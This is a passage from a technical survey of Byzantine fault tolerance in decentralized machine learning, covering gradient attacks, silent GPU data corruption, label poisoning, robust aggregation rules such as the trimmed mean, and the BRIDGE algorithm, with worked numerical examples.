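Noise also makes Byzantine nodes harder to detect. If honest messages vary around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one in six is 1.1 or higher. A Byzantine node that always sends 1.1 therefore doesn't stand out in any single step, even though its errors are always in the same direction.

Baruch and colleagues showed in 2019 that such small errors could defeat several defences designed for arbitrary values. Their attackers estimated the mean and spread of the honest gradients, then shifted their own gradients by an amount within that spread. The defences screened for values far from the rest, so the shifted gradients passed. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, cite the work as evidence that biased gradients can corrupt a model or even make training diverge.

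Later defences, including the one by He and colleagues, use momentum, in which each node averages its gradients over many steps. Averaging 100 independent errors reduces their standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01. A constant bias of 0.1 stays the same size, so it is now ten standard deviations from the honest mean. The attacker has to make its bias much smaller to remain hidden.

Momentum doesn't remove differences that come from the data. Node D's data favour 1.2 at every step, so its gradients keep pointing towards 1.2 however long it averages them. A Byzantine node can indefinitely imitate an honest node with unusual data, so heterogeneity limits what any defence can achieve.

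### FedSharp: channel noise and attackers together

*FedSharp*, by Sinha and colleagues, models channel noise and Byzantine senders separately. Every model arrives with independent random noise added to each parameter, whoever sent it. Byzantine nodes have access to all the honest models and send either random numbers or the mean of the honest models with a large change to one parameter. Sinha and colleagues call the second a hidden attack.

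Channel noise accumulates because each node starts from models that already contain noise from earlier links. Training pulls the model back towards the minimum and gradually removes the old noise. The two effects balance when the noise variance is about

σ²/(2qρh)

Here σ² is the noise variance of one link, q is the number of received models that a node averages, ρ is the step size, and h measures how sharply the loss curves. Decentralized gradient descent usually brings honest nodes into closer agreement by shrinking the step size, but a smaller step size also weakens the pull and lets more noise build up when links are noisy.

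In the experiments, σ was 0.01 and the step size fell to about 0.0019. With h = 1, a node that uses a single received model accumulates noise of about 0.16, sixteen times the noise of one link. Averaging 33 models reduces this to 0.028.

But averaging more models can let in more attackers. Picking only the model with the lowest loss doesn't solve this, because a hidden attacker's model can fit the data better than an honest one. This is possible because the mean of the honest models contains less noise than any one of them.

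FedSharp combines screening with averaging. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a ring of 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, in which each node keeps the latest models from the 66 nodes before it. At least 33 of these models are honest. The node then does the following:

1. It takes the median of the 66 models for each parameter and discards any model whose deviation from the median is concentrated in very few parameters.
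2. It ranks the remaining models by their loss on its own data and averages the best 33.
3. It trains from this average, with one penalty that favours models whose loss is less sensitive to noise and another for moving far from the average.

On handwritten digits, FedSharp reached 93.5% to 94.9% accuracy. *Basil*, which uses only the received model with the lowest loss, reached 29.4% to 38.1%. When the attackers sent random numbers, *Basil* rejected every false model, but its accuracy was still low. It was about as low with no Byzantine nodes, so the noise must have been the main cause.

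On small colour photographs, FedSharp's accuracy was 32.8% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% to 30.5% for *Basil*. Guessing would give 10%. In one test, FedSharp scored 33.0% and a version of *Basil* in which nodes share some of their data scored 31.6%. Sinha and colleagues caution that a single run cannot establish so small a difference.

The first screening step works against the hidden attack because that attack changes one parameter a lot. An attack that makes small changes to many parameters, like that of Baruch and colleagues, would pass this step, and only the loss ranking could then stop it. Sinha and colleagues did not test such an attack.

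### Nodes that resend old results

A node can also send a value that was once correct. If E resends its step-12 model as its result for step 14, the message is false, whereas a correct model that arrives late is only a timing fault.

Taherpour and Wang distinguish lazy nodes from Byzantine ones, and their lazy nodes may do this. In their protocol, every node exchanges models with its neighbours. Some nodes also keep signed records of who sent which model, and vote on which models the network may use. Lazy nodes keep these records and vote correctly, so only Byzantine nodes matter in the proof that the network never accepts two conflicting decisions. The proof requires that Byzantine nodes make up less than a third of the record-keepers.

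In training, however, a lazy node normally counts as Byzantine under Definition 1. It breaks the message clause if it computes a new model but sends the old one, and the rule clause if it skips the computation and truthfully sends the model it still holds. Taherpour and Wang's training goal excludes the data of both lazy and Byzantine nodes.

Lazy nodes also affect whether the protocol can make progress. With 15 nodes, the proof that a round finishes assumes that at least 11 nodes each receive 11 models that pass the initial checks. One check rejects a model as stale if it is almost identical to the receiver's own previous model. If the checks caught every stale or false model, the round would need 11 nodes that are neither lazy nor Byzantine. At most four nodes could then be lazy or Byzantine, and this combined count is the one Definition 1 would give.

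Taherpour and Wang tested 15 nodes on handwritten digits. With a method that doesn't check incoming models, raising the intended Byzantine share from 10% to 30% cut accuracy from 93.8% to 87.0%. The same increase in lazy nodes, which send stale models, cut accuracy from 93.0% to 91.0%. They explain that stale models mainly slow training, while Byzantine models push it in the wrong direction.

The 2-point drop is weak evidence that lazy nodes do harm, because two settings with the same number of faulty nodes differed by almost as much. Under their rounding rule, Byzantine shares of 20% and 25% both mean three nodes out of 15, yet the reported accuracies are 91.8% and 90.0%. Lazy nodes can still do harm, since in the five-node example a node that kept repeating 0.8 eventually pulled all the others to that value.

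### Wrong results without an alarm

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result. The corruption is called "silent" because there is no error signal, but the node keeps sending messages, unlike a fail-silent node, which stops. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, contrast silent data corruption with crashes and with errors that the hardware or software detects, both of which engineers notice immediately.

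If the chip corrupts E's update, E breaks the rule clause because it has not applied g_E. It still truthfully reports the model it holds. Nobody intended the error, and two faulty chips do not coordinate.

The size of the error depends on where it strikes. Many models train with 16-bit numbers in a format called bfloat16, which stores a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent that sets its scale. Suppose all five nodes should hold 1.0 and one bit of E's value flips:

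| Bit that flips | E's value | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 1.008 | 1.002 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | infinity | infinity |

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in this format while training small language models. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Real faults may be more complicated. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in the circuits of a graphics processor (GPU), where single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

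### How often it happens and what it does to the model

The best measurements come from data centres, where thousands of GPUs train one model. Although this is not decentralized learning, the GPUs also combine their results by plain averaging or summing, so one wrong gradient can reach every copy of the model.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the interruptions of a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 of them, or 5.5%, while GPU memory failures caused 155. Automated systems handled many of the other failures well, but these 37 often needed manual investigation, which took several hours to several days. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

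*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked at the same company, and 40% appeared after about a year of use.

Such counts include only the errors that somebody noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that permanent GPU faults can distort a model's parameters without any anomaly in the loss. A silent error can also end in a crash that looks like a software bug. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a wrong result gave a block of data the wrong dimensions, and the program crashed at a later line of code that was correct.

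In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The errors were mostly small. In the worst case, the faulty gradient differed from the correct one by 5.1% of the correct one's size. When they trained a model from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on all the machines, but the parameters on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy one.

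When Ma and colleagues adapted an existing model to new tasks, most of the faulty machines again produced models that did about as well as the healthy machine's. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a set of reading-comprehension questions, and the finished model answered none correctly. The average effect of silent corruption is therefore a poor predictor of the worst outcome.

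Altenbernd and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often errors occurred. They repeatedly flipped one particularly harmful bit while training their smallest model for 1,000 steps. The final loss was 4.30 without errors, 4.33 with errors at one step in a hundred, 4.77 with errors at one step in ten, and 7.38 with errors at every step. Errors at one step in a thousand made no visible difference.

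A safeguard can also make an error worse. Training programs often shrink a gradient whose size G exceeds a maximum τ by multiplying it by τ/G. If one corrupted value makes G infinite, this factor is zero and the whole gradient disappears. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that when many GPUs combine their gradients before applying this limit, one faulty chip could discard the work of all the others for that training step.

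### Checking by recomputation

A healthy chip gives exactly the same result each time it runs the same program on the same inputs, so repeating a step and comparing the two results can reveal an error. Everything else has to be identical, including the random choice of examples and the order in which the chip adds numbers, because a different order changes the rounding. Zheng and colleagues found that keeping all this identical had no measurable effect on training speed.

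Repeating every step would double the computation, so most systems first look for a warning sign that takes little computation to detect. Altenbernd and colleagues watch for a sudden change in the size of the model's updates and repeat the latest step when they see one. They tested this with errors about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 3.50 without errors, 3.61 with errors, and 3.50 with errors and recomputation. The two larger models recovered just as fully. The monitoring added about 1% to the training time. However, they switched the errors off during the repeated step, which made recovery easier than it might be on a faulty chip.

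Lei and colleagues use checksums to check matrix products. If C is the product of matrices A and B, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, which is much quicker to compute than C. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so the system treats a mismatch only as suspicious and repeats the computation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Together with other checks, this method slowed training by 0.86%. After it was introduced, other tests found only one more incident.

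Warning signs that take little computation to check miss some errors, especially small ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports tests on two small language models, with errors in 10, 1,000 or 100,000 values at a time. For one model, the checks detected 43% of the smallest errors and 86% of the largest. Across both models, they detected about two thirds of the errors, with one false alarm in 1,628 error-free steps.

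If a chip makes the same mistake every time, repeating the step on that chip won't reveal the error. Among the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some failed in every repetition of a problematic step and others in as few as one in 100 million. Their system finds faulty GPUs by giving two halves of the cluster the same data and comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the results. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Hash comparisons also exposed subtle software bugs in a distributed training program, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

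In decentralized learning, node E's neighbours can't repeat its step because they don't have its data, but E can repeat the step itself or have a second machine at the same site do so. Ma and colleagues suggest a spare machine that repeats the work of a different node at each step, but hospitals, for example, would have to give that machine access to their patients' records. Self-checking works if E's owner wants correct results, but an intruder who controls E could skip the check or lie about its outcome.

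### Is the worst-case definition too strong?

Researchers who use the Byzantine model often assume that faulty nodes can do things a broken chip cannot. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis include hardware defects among the causes of Byzantine behaviour, but they also let Byzantine nodes cooperate, see honest nodes' gradients and use unlimited computing power. Training with their defence was about 5% less accurate and took about 24% longer to converge than unprotected training. The later checks by Lei and colleagues added less than 1% overhead. The two systems are too different for an exact comparison, but anyone worried only about faulty chips would have good reason to prefer the checks.

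However, a milder model of benign noise with bounded variance does not cover hardware errors, because they can produce infinite values. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

The errors are not independent from step to step either. All the faults that Lei and colleagues found were permanent and recurred on the same GPUs, so the resulting errors may not cancel over time. The fault bound b suits this pattern because it counts nodes rather than errors. The 37 interruptions at Meta came from seven machines, so they would add only seven to b if each machine were one node.

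The broad definition is therefore reasonable for hardware errors, but not every node needs the most demanding defence. If E checks its own work and sends nothing when the results disagree, as a fail-stop processor would, its neighbours see a missing message instead of a false value. If E then stops for good, Su and Vaidya's stronger guarantee for crashes applies, and every honest node's data count in full. The bound b on Byzantine nodes still has to cover attackers and any faulty chips whose errors the check misses.

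## Nodes that follow the rule on corrupted data

Suppose that somebody at node E has marked a batch of spam emails as harmless. E applies the agreed rule g_E to these emails correctly and sends its neighbours the resulting model. Researchers call this data poisoning, or label poisoning if only the labels are false. Repeating the training step, which can expose a faulty chip, can't expose false data, because both runs use the same data and give the same result.

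### Honest or Byzantine?

Whether E is Byzantine under Yang and Bajwa's Definition 1 depends on whether the rule g_j, which takes the node's data as an input, requires those data to be correct. If g_E applies to whatever data the node holds, E is honest, because it applied the right function and broadcast the true result. If g_E means training on E's correct data, E applied a different function and is Byzantine.

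Papers differ on whether a node that follows the algorithm on corrupted data is Byzantine. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, write that a poisoned node "follows the prescribed algorithm correctly". Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, likewise distinguish poisoned nodes from Byzantine ones, which disobey the protocol. Blanchard and colleagues, however, list biased local datasets among the causes of Byzantine behaviour. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, count "intermittent data corruption" as a Byzantine failure in their introduction, but treat data poisoning as a separate, weaker threat in their formal model.

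Both readings have awkward consequences. In the five-node example, suppose E's true value of 0.8 has been recorded as 2.8, so plain averaging gives 1.4 instead of 1.0. If E is honest, its loss belongs in the training goal, so the "correct" answer is 1.4 and the run would count as a success under a theorem about honest nodes. If false data make a node Byzantine, one wrong label is enough. Few large datasets are free of wrong labels, so nearly all n nodes might count toward the fault bound b.

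Papers on poisoning usually treat poisoned nodes as a separate class. These nodes follow the rule, but the training goal excludes their losses. In this section, a clean node is one that follows the rule on sound data. The goal in the example is then 1.05, the mean of A to D.

A Byzantine node can do anything a poisoned node can, because it can send whatever the rule would produce from false data. A method that tolerates b Byzantine nodes therefore tolerates b poisoned ones too. A poisoned node has less freedom, because it sends the same model to all its neighbours and can't change its behaviour in response to what the others send, as its data are fixed before training starts. For some losses, false data can change a gradient by only a limited amount.

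### Is a Byzantine defence excessive against false data?

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, for a large class of problems, defending against Byzantine nodes is not "an overkill" even if the real danger is false data. It was reasonable to doubt this, because the Byzantine model usually assumes that faulty nodes know everything about the system, which real ones rarely do.

The setting has a central server, and fewer than half of the nodes are faulty. The clean nodes' average loss doesn't have to be convex, but it must have a noticeable slope wherever it is above its minimum, so that training can't get stuck. The measure of success is the excess loss, which is the clean nodes' average loss at the final model minus the lowest possible value of that loss.

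Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that under poisoning alone, no gradient-based method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(b/n) · (ζ²/μ)

Here ζ² measures how much the clean nodes' gradients differ, and a larger μ means a steeper loss. They then prove that a known defence, which combines momentum at each node with the trimmed mean at the server, achieves this order even if the b faulty nodes are Byzantine, as long as b stays clearly below n/2. The number of steps it needs is also of the best possible order, unless the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others.

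The proof for poisoning, like Su and Vaidya's proofs, uses two cases that look alike. In an example with five nodes, squared losses and b = 1, the losses computed from the nodes' data are lowest at 0 for A to D and at 2 for E.

- If E is poisoned, the best model for the clean nodes is 0.
- If D is poisoned, the clean nodes are A, B, C and E, and their best model is 0.5.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The best compromise is 0.25, which has an excess loss of ½ · 0.25², or about 0.03, in either case. All five nodes follow the rule throughout, so the proof doesn't need any arbitrary messages.

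The example also shows why the ability to send arbitrary messages may add little to the harm done by false data. Suppose D is poisoned and the server uses the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest gradients. One of these is always E's, and the model settles at 0, which is 0.5 too low and gives an excess loss of 0.125. If D were Byzantine and sent a huge positive gradient, the server would drop it along with E's, and the model would again settle at 0. A huge negative gradient would move the model to 2/3, which is closer to the right answer. No message from D can move the model outside the range from 0 to 2/3, so the false data already do as much harm as a Byzantine node could.

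"Optimal" here means optimal up to constant factors, which can be large. In this example, the theorem on the trimmed mean guarantees only that the excess loss is at most 9. A defence designed for poisoning could therefore be several times better without contradicting the result.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider false examples scattered over all the nodes. If c of each node's m examples are false, the unavoidable excess loss grows by the order of

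(c/m) · (σ²/μ)

where σ² measures how much the gradients of a single node's examples differ. To achieve this, each node takes a trimmed mean over its own examples before the server takes one over the nodes. The added term doesn't depend on how much the nodes differ from one another. If they differ a lot, one fully poisoned node in ten therefore does more harm than one false example in ten at every node. This analysis also removes the need to call a node Byzantine because of a few wrong labels.

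These results cover attackers who want to make the model worse overall. An attacker might instead want the model to fail on one kind of input, for example by letting through spam from a particular sender. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave such targeted attacks for future work.

### A gap on new data

In the main setting of Farhadkhani and colleagues, nodes draw a fresh example at every step. Real nodes usually reuse a fixed set of examples, and the trained model may do better on these than on new ones. This difference is called the generalization error. Boudou and colleagues, whose setting also has a server, prove that Byzantine nodes can increase this error more than poisoned nodes can.

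They use a property called stability, which is defined by training two models on data that differ in only one example at one clean node. Stability is the largest difference between the two models' losses over all possible examples. If it is at most ε, so is the expected generalization error, because a model that would have turned out much the same without a particular example can't have gained much from training on it.

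The server in their analysis uses a rule called SMEA. It looks at every group of n − b gradients, picks the group whose members vary least, and averages that group. For convex losses, b faulty nodes worsen stability by

- the order of b/(n − b) if they are poisoned
- at least the order of √(b/(n − 2b)) if they are Byzantine and b is at least n/3

With n = 30 and b = 14, the two terms are 14/16 = 0.875 and √(14/2) ≈ 2.65, ignoring constants. With b = 10, they are 0.5 and 1. The gap widens as b approaches half of n. Both terms grow with the number of steps and the step size.

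The proof for Byzantine nodes constructs a bad case. With n = 30 and b = 14, there are 16 clean nodes. Their losses are linear, so their gradients stay the same whatever the model's parameters are. Eight always send a gradient of 1 and the other eight always send −1.

1. The 14 Byzantine nodes all send 2.51.
2. SMEA picks these 14 gradients and two of the clean gradients of 1. This group has a variance of 0.25, while the 16 clean gradients have a variance of 1.
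3. The average of the chosen group is 2.32, so the model moves steadily in one direction, although the clean gradients average zero.
4. Now one example at a clean node changes. The Byzantine nodes see every message, notice the change and switch to a huge value.
5. SMEA drops them and averages the clean gradients, and the model hardly moves.

A single example thus determines whether the model moves far away or stays where it is.

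Poisoned nodes can't do this, because their data are fixed in advance and the loss limits their gradients to between −1 and 1. But they can still make SMEA's choice depend on one example. For example, three nodes, one of them poisoned, might have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets 0.495. If changing one of the first node's ten examples moves that node's gradient to −0.1, the closest pair becomes −0.1 and −1, and the average becomes −0.55. In a larger system, one changed example can replace at most b of the n − b chosen gradients, which is where b/(n − b) comes from.

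Poor stability doesn't always mean a large generalization error, so Boudou and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the two are exactly proportional. They computed the errors for 15 nodes with one to seven faulty, and the Byzantine attack caused a larger error than the worst poisoning in every case. They have not proved whether the gap when fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty is a constant factor or grows with the number of nodes.

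These findings are compatible with those of Farhadkhani and colleagues. Excess loss on the training data depends on how well the server estimates the right direction at each step, and false data can mislead the server about as badly as arbitrary messages can. Stability depends on how far apart two whole runs end up, and a node that can react to what it sees can drive them further apart than false data can. The Byzantine result is a worst case for one rule, so it doesn't mean that every Byzantine attack is worse than poisoning. It also relies on a server that receives all n gradients, so it doesn't automatically apply to a network in which each node receives messages only from its neighbours.

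Boudou and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, with which a node can show that it computed its update from data it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. This would limit a Byzantine node to the behavior of a poisoned one, much as reliable broadcast limits it to the behavior of a malicious one. The node could still commit to false data, so the others would also need a training method that tolerates poisoning.

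### When plain averaging does better

Farhadkhani and colleagues allow a poisoned node's data to be anything. If only the labels can be false, a defence against Byzantine nodes may do worse than no defence. Peng and colleagues showed this in 2024 for training with a server. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to networks without a server.

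In the 2026 paper's opening experiment, ten nodes learn to recognise handwritten digits, and each node has images of only one digit. One node is poisoned and labels every digit d as 9 − d, so if it holds the 3s, it labels them all as 6s. Peng and colleagues tried a densely connected network and a fan, in which the nine clean nodes form a line and the poisoned node is linked to all of them. Plain weighted averaging worked well on both networks. Five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, became much less accurate on the fan, where they were less accurate than weighted averaging.

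Averaging can work because a false label has a limited effect on the gradient. In the simple classifier that the 2024 paper analyses, the gradient for an example is its features multiplied by the errors in the predicted probabilities. If the model gives an email a 70% chance of being spam, the error is −0.3 when the label is "spam" and 0.7 when it is "harmless". The error always lies between −1 and 1. The paper proves that the gradient is at most twice the size of the example's features, whatever the label. One poisoned node in ten can therefore shift the average gradient by only a tenth of a limited amount, whereas a single arbitrary message can shift it by any amount.

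This limit doesn't cover all data poisoning. If the features can be false too, or if the model predicts a quantity and the loss is squared, false data can produce a gradient of any size. In the five-node example, E's value could have been recorded as a million instead of 2.8.

Robust rules do badly here because clean nodes with very different data look suspicious. If only one node has images of the digit 7, its gradients stand out, and a rule that drops or shrinks unusual values will drop or shrink much of what the network could learn about 7s. The 2024 paper measured this with a small neural network, a server and ten nodes, one of which was poisoned in the runs with flipped labels. FABA is a rule that repeatedly drops the gradient farthest from the average, and LFighter groups the gradients into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned. The table gives the percentage of digits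 classified correctly:

| Nodes' data | Labels flipped at one node | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Similar | All | 94.2 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Moderately different | None | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| Moderately different | All | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Very different | None | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
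| Very different | All | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

When the nodes had similar data, the choice of rule hardly mattered. With moderately different data and all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter were about 11 points better than the plain mean. With very different data, the plain mean was best, but this pattern has exceptions. At a setting between moderately and very different data, with all labels flipped, LFighter reached 94.0% and the plain mean 83.1%. So a user who knows only that the nodes' data are "quite different" can't be sure which rule will do better.

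Without a server, the shape of the network matters too. The 2026 paper identifies three conditions under which the weighted average can beat robust rules, provided that the nodes' data are different enough:

- Poisoned nodes make up a smaller share of the whole network than of some clean node's neighbourhood.
- The clean nodes would be disconnected without the poisoned ones.
- The clean nodes are only sparsely connected, and poisoned nodes make up a large share of some neighbourhood.

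The condition about shares comes from the error bounds. When the nodes' data differ greatly, the error of the best robust rules the paper analyses scales with the square of the largest local share, while the error of the weighted average scales with the square of the global share. On the dense network, these shares are 1/9 and 1/10, so the weighted average has only a slight advantage. On the fan, a node at the end of the line combines only its own model, one clean neighbour's and the poisoned node's, so the local share is 1/3, while the global share is still 1/10. The paper's guarantee for robust rules doesn't hold on the fan, because the line of clean nodes is too poorly connected.

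The result for averaging requires that the weights applied to each node's model total one across all the nodes that average it, which equal weighting doesn't achieve on the fan. The poisoned node there would have 10/44, or 23%, of the long-run influence instead of 10%, by the formula of Palmieri and colleagues.

A line of ten nodes with the poisoned node somewhere in the middle meets the condition that the clean nodes are disconnected without it. A robust rule that ignores the poisoned node cuts the line in two, and neither part can learn the other's digits. With plain averaging, the poisoned node combines its neighbours' models correctly and passes on the result, so each side can learn from the other. In tests where the data differed greatly between nodes, five robust rules lost a lot of accuracy on this network, and the weighted average did best. A Byzantine node in the same place could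 alter everything that passed through it.

The advantage depends on the data here as well. Some robust rules did better than averaging on the fan when the nodes had similar data. On a harder image task on the dense network, the weighted average did worse than the robust rules when the nodes had similar or moderately different data, and came a close second when their data was very different. The proofs also assume that nodes compute exact gradients from all their data, although some of the experiments used random samples.

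### Guessing the fault class wrongly

The fault class a user expects leads to different choices of training method:

| Expected fault | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Average the models that arrive in the current step |
| False labels, very different data | Weighted average, especially in a sparse network |
| False labels, similar or moderately different data | Usually a robust rule |
| Any false data, or Byzantine nodes | A robust rule |

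Suppose a group of hospitals with very different patients expects only labelling mistakes and chooses the weighted average. If an intruder takes over one hospital's computer, nothing limits the damage, because a single Byzantine node can shift any weighted average by any amount.

Now suppose the hospitals prepare for Byzantine nodes, but labelling mistakes are the only fault. In the 2024 experiment with very different data, the trimmed mean classified 72.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 85.1% for the plain mean. Without false labels, the figures were 80.1% and 94.6%. Preparing for an intruder who never comes is less dangerous than trusting a real one, but it would lower the hospitals' accuracy in every run. A robust rule is the safer choice if an intrusion is a realistic possibility, but the weighted average is easier to justify if trustworthy people run all the machines and the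 data are very different.

A user can also choose a robust rule but set b too low by counting poisoned nodes as honest. Suppose that, among the five nodes with b = 1, E is Byzantine and sends 100, while D's value has been wrongly recorded as 50. Node A drops the largest and smallest of its neighbours' values, 100 and 0.9, then averages its own 1.0 with the remaining 1.1 and 50 to get about 17.4. D has followed the rule exactly, but the trimmed mean needs b = 2 to exclude its value, and five nodes are too few for that.

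## How the definition is used to prove that training succeeds

The trimmed mean can fail if b is too low, so a proof that training succeeds has to limit how many nodes are Byzantine. It also has to limit where they are and what they can do.

### Completing the threat model

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish a total bound, where at most b nodes in the whole network are faulty, from a local bound, where at most b neighbours of any honest node are faulty. Under a local bound, the total can be much larger than b. For example, if every third node in a ring of twelve is Byzantine, a local bound of 1 holds even though there are four Byzantine nodes. These nodes separate the honest ones into isolated pairs, so a local bound alone doesn't ensure that the honest nodes can learn together. Yang and Bajwa use a total bound and allow for the worst case, in which all b Byzantine nodes are neighbours of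 the same honest node.

LeBlanc et al. assume that faulty nodes know everything, including one another's plans. A proof that holds against such nodes also holds against weaker faults, such as a broken chip. He et al. assume that Byzantine nodes can't change the model stored on an honest node or alter messages between two honest nodes.

Nodes can also verify who sent each message, as in *Basil*, so Byzantine nodes can't forge identities. He et al. treat fake identities as a separate problem, which is hard to solve without some central authority.

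### Why position can matter more than number

The weight of the attackers' links matters more than their number. In the notation of He and colleagues, δ_i is the total weight that an honest node i gives to its Byzantine neighbours when it averages, and δ_max is the largest δ_i in the network. In the five-node network with equal weights, δ_i is 1/5 for each of A to D.

Even a tiny δ can be fatal if the honest nodes are poorly connected, as in He and colleagues' network of two fully connected groups with a single link between them. In their proof, one Byzantine node has one link into each group. All nodes in the left group hold 0, and the goal is the average over all honest nodes. There are two cases:

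- The right group also holds 0, and the Byzantine node imitates a whole group of nodes that hold 1. The true average is 0.
- The right group holds 1, and the Byzantine node imitates a group that holds 0. The true average is 0.5.

In both cases, the left group appears to be linked to one group that holds 0 and another that holds 1, and it cannot determine which is real. It must therefore produce the same answer both times, which is wrong by at least 0.25 in one case. With 100 nodes in each group, the Byzantine node controls only two of 9,903 links, yet no method can guarantee a good result.

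*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* measures how much an attacker gains by choosing which nodes to take over. Five of 50 nodes were Byzantine, and the honest nodes used plain weighted averaging to learn to recognise handwritten digits. In each of 30 rounds, the Byzantine nodes added the same large error to the models they sent. The attacker chose positions by a score that adds up, over all rounds, how much of the honest nodes' averages comes from Byzantine nodes, directly or through other nodes. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

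| Network | Random positions | Nodes with most neighbours | Positions chosen by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five, joined in a ring | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 |
| Groups of five, each linked to four others | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| Dense core, sparse periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.6 |

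Position mattered most in networks where some nodes are much better connected than others. But in the network with links only between nearby nodes, targeting the nodes with the most neighbours was no better than targeting nodes at random, perhaps because several of the nodes with the most neighbours influenced the same region.

The positions of the Byzantine nodes can also decide whether a defence appears to work. The study tested BALANCE, in which each node accepts only models close to its own, with four Byzantine nodes out of 20. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor that makes the model read any digit marked with a small white square as a 0. In the positions used in BALANCE's original evaluation, the backdoor worked on 39.2% of marked images in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. When the attackers took the best-scoring positions instead, it worked on 99.8% and 82.4%. A test with one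 arbitrary placement is therefore weak evidence that a defence tolerates b Byzantine nodes, whereas a proof has to cover every placement its assumptions allow.

### BRIDGE, line by line

Yang and Bajwa's BRIDGE combines decentralized gradient descent with the trimmed mean. Each honest node j does the following:

1. It starts with any model, for example one in which every parameter is zero.
2. It broadcasts its current model w_j(t).
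3. It receives a model from every neighbour.
4. For each parameter k separately, it finds the b neighbours that sent the smallest values.
5. It finds the b neighbours that sent the largest values for the same parameter.
6. It drops these 2b values and keeps the others.
7. It averages the values it kept with its own and takes a gradient step.

If node j has d_j neighbours, line 7 is

[w_j(t+1)]_k = (1/(d_j − 2b + 1)) · Σ_i [w_i(t)]_k − ρ(t) · [∇f_j(w_j(t))]_k

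where the sum covers node j and the neighbours whose values it kept. The node then returns to line 2.

The earlier ByRDiE trims in the same way but updates only one parameter at a time. Updating every parameter of a million-parameter model once therefore takes at least a million exchanges with ByRDiE, but only one with BRIDGE.

In the five-node example with b = 1 and E sending 100, trimming without gradient steps takes A, B and D to 1.1 in one step. C keeps its own value of 0.9 and drops 1.0 instead, so it averages 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 and gets 1.067. The gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 0.3 to 0.033. If E keeps sending 100, C moves two thirds of the remaining way to 1.1 at every step, so the four nodes end up agreeing on 1.1, while the mean of their starting values was 1.05. Trimming kept out the 100 but also removed low honest values, which caused this small error.

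### Rewriting a false value as a mixture of honest ones

E can get a false value past the trimming by sending a less extreme one, such as 1.15. Node A then receives 0.9, 1.1, 1.15 and 1.2, drops 0.9 and 1.2, and averages 1.1 and 1.15 with its own 1.0 to get 1.083.

But 1.15 lies between the two honest values that A dropped, so it is a mixture of them:

1.15 = (1/6) · 0.9 + (5/6) · 1.2

A's new value is therefore the same as if A had averaged only honest values, with these weights:

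(1/3) · 1.0 + (1/3) · 1.1 + (1/18) · 0.9 + (5/18) · 1.2 = 1.083

Yang and Bajwa show that the average an honest node computes after trimming is always a weighted average of honest values. The node has at most b Byzantine neighbours, and it drops the b largest and b smallest values. If a Byzantine value survives, at most b − 1 Byzantine values were dropped, so the node dropped at least one honest value at each end. The surviving Byzantine value lies between these two honest values and is therefore a weighted average of them. If no Byzantine value survives, the node averages only honest values.

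The whole network's update then needs no terms for Byzantine nodes. Let x(t) list the honest nodes' values for one parameter, and let G(t) list the corresponding gradients. Then

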